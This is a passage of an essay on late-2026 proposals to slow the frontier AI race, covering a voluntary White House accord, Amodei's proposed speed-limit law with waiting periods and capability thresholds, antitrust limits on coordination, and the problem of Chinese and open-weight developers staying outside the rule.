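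In Gan's model, complete openness would also end the race. If every developer published its capability research immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But real companies publish late and keep their best ideas secret, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

### The proposals of late 2026

Ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. As Gan describes the text, each company agreed on September 29 to four layers of protection:

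- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and places no limit on speed. It says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, but even if they became law, each company could still choose its own pace. Gan concludes that the Accord can make AI safer but will not slow the race.

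That is right about the Accord as it stands, but the auditors may be more useful than this suggests. A speed limit needs someone inside each company who can tell whether the company is obeying it, and the Accord gets companies used to having such people. To check a speed limit, auditors who examine safety controls would still need new instructions and access to records of how a company uses its computers.

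Amodei's plan of November 30 goes much further. Amodei calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a five-part law, which Parekh summarizes. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Proposed rule | What it would change |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments when training or internal use of a frontier model begins | Regulators hear about dangers before release |
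| Tests by the government or licensed testers, who can block a release or internal training | A developer can no longer race with a model that fails |
| Outside evaluators with the access of an employee | Others notice a violation sooner |
| A wait before a much more capable model helps to build the next one | A lead grows more slowly, so the first-mover gain is smaller |
| Capability thresholds that a developer may cross only with matching safety | Speed depends on safety for everyone |

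Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), though Amodei says the company may lengthen it over time. The current gap is a rough measure of how much longer a worried developer would wait if its rivals had to do the same.

Anthropic's other step, delaying its next training run from November to January at the earliest, did set the company back. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks is a lot when American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

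The waiting period would probably delay development by less than its length, because researchers can keep working with older models in the meantime. Even if each day of waiting delayed development by a full day, 90-day waits for four new models would add only about a year. In Gan's calibration, a common rule that delays development by a year lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent, while the full rule lowers it to 6 percent.

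The capability thresholds could do more, since they resemble the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms advance only as fast as safety does. But they are also the vaguest part of the plan. Someone would have to decide how much safety a given capability requires, and what to do if a developer disagreed. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that nobody knows yet what pacing would mean in practice, so opponents can attack things its supporters don't want and supporters can promise benefits it might not bring.

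### Agreements between competitors

A joint slowdown may conflict with competition law, which exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to offer customers less, because it delays better products. Section 1 of America's Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty has a similar rule. Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may not accept the public benefit of such an agreement as a defense. Consumers had already sued four developers over the September calls for a slowdown. Gan writes that even the Accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

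Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers make separate promises without discussing them, and let an auditor tell the other developers when a model fails a test. Separate promises are legally safer but do less to resolve the Prisoner's Dilemma, since a developer cannot make its restraint conditional on a rival's if the two may not discuss it. The auditor is a better solution because each company signs a contract only with the auditor, and each contract can require a pause whenever any company's model fails.

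Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, as it has exempted other kinds of cooperation, or impose the limit itself, which would require no agreement among the companies. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) noted in mid-September that Congress had already written the antitrust bill that developers had asked for. That week, House leaders instead scheduled a vote on who pays for data centers' electricity, and the Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility. The companies lack the means to meet that responsibility while antitrust law discourages them from coordinating.

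A common rule may also protect whoever is ahead when it begins, because slowing everyone equally keeps them in the same order. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that the company whose chief executive called for a slowdown was winning the race, so some suspicion is reasonable. In Gan's model, keeping competitors out makes the race safer, since the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two developers and 81 percent with four or five. But the model leaves out prices and the political power of two companies that control such an important technology.

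Amodei proposes limiting the rule to companies at the frontier, which would spare small companies the expense but would not help a company that is about to reach the frontier and would have to stop there. The loser's share in Tan's scheme would compensate such a company, which is an argument for combining the two proposals.

### Developers outside the rule

Scientific American reported that Anthropic set two conditions for a pause to hold. All the leading developers would have to take part, and they would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Chinese companies and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the most likely to stay out.

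Suppose that two of the three developers obey the common rule and the third keeps racing at its old pace. By Gan's formulas, the chance of catastrophe is then about 39 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three obey and 75 percent if none do. So, unlike in the RAND model, an incomplete rule still removes about half the danger. But the third developer finishes more than four years early and has about a 96 percent chance of winning the prize, so the other two would be unlikely to obey for long.

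In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought fears of China catching up were exaggerated. They expected pauses to be short, American export controls to keep the best chips out of China, and Chinese companies to avoid frontier language models for fear of their own government. The last reason is weaker now, since Chinese developers follow closely behind American ones. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead.

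A lead of that size allows one wait of 60 to 90 days, and perhaps several if the Chinese companies depend on copying American models. It is too short for Gan's common rule, which would delay the end of the dangerous period by 51 months. A slowdown that long would need China's agreement. Amodei wants to seek cooperation with China while keeping the export controls, which give the United States time for restraint but may make China less willing to cooperate.

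Open-weight models are harder to pause because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Alaga and Schuett therefore propose that developers in their scheme keep frontier models behind an interface the developers can switch off. Developers that make their money from open models are unlikely to join on those terms, so a law would have to apply to them before they release a model.

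### Before attention fades

Alaga and Schuett expect public pressure to weaken if pauses are rare, as journalists move on to other subjects. Developers may also use quiet periods to persuade people that the rules were excessive.

Their scheme partly answers this objection. While they are alarmed, developers can sign a contract that obliges them to pause years later, after a test that nobody outside the industry has heard of. Negotiating the contract still takes time, so it helps to draft it beforehand. Leicht expects governments to try to slow AI at some point and warns that, without preparation, they will adopt a flawed version.

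Binding rules take much longer than voluntary ones, as 2026 showed. The voluntary Accord took ten weeks. Amodei proposed a law more than four months after the break-in became public, and Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats were to take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any law would have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

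States can act without the president. Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to let states set stricter rules in most areas. A limit in one large state could bind every developer that does business there, unless Congress overrode it.
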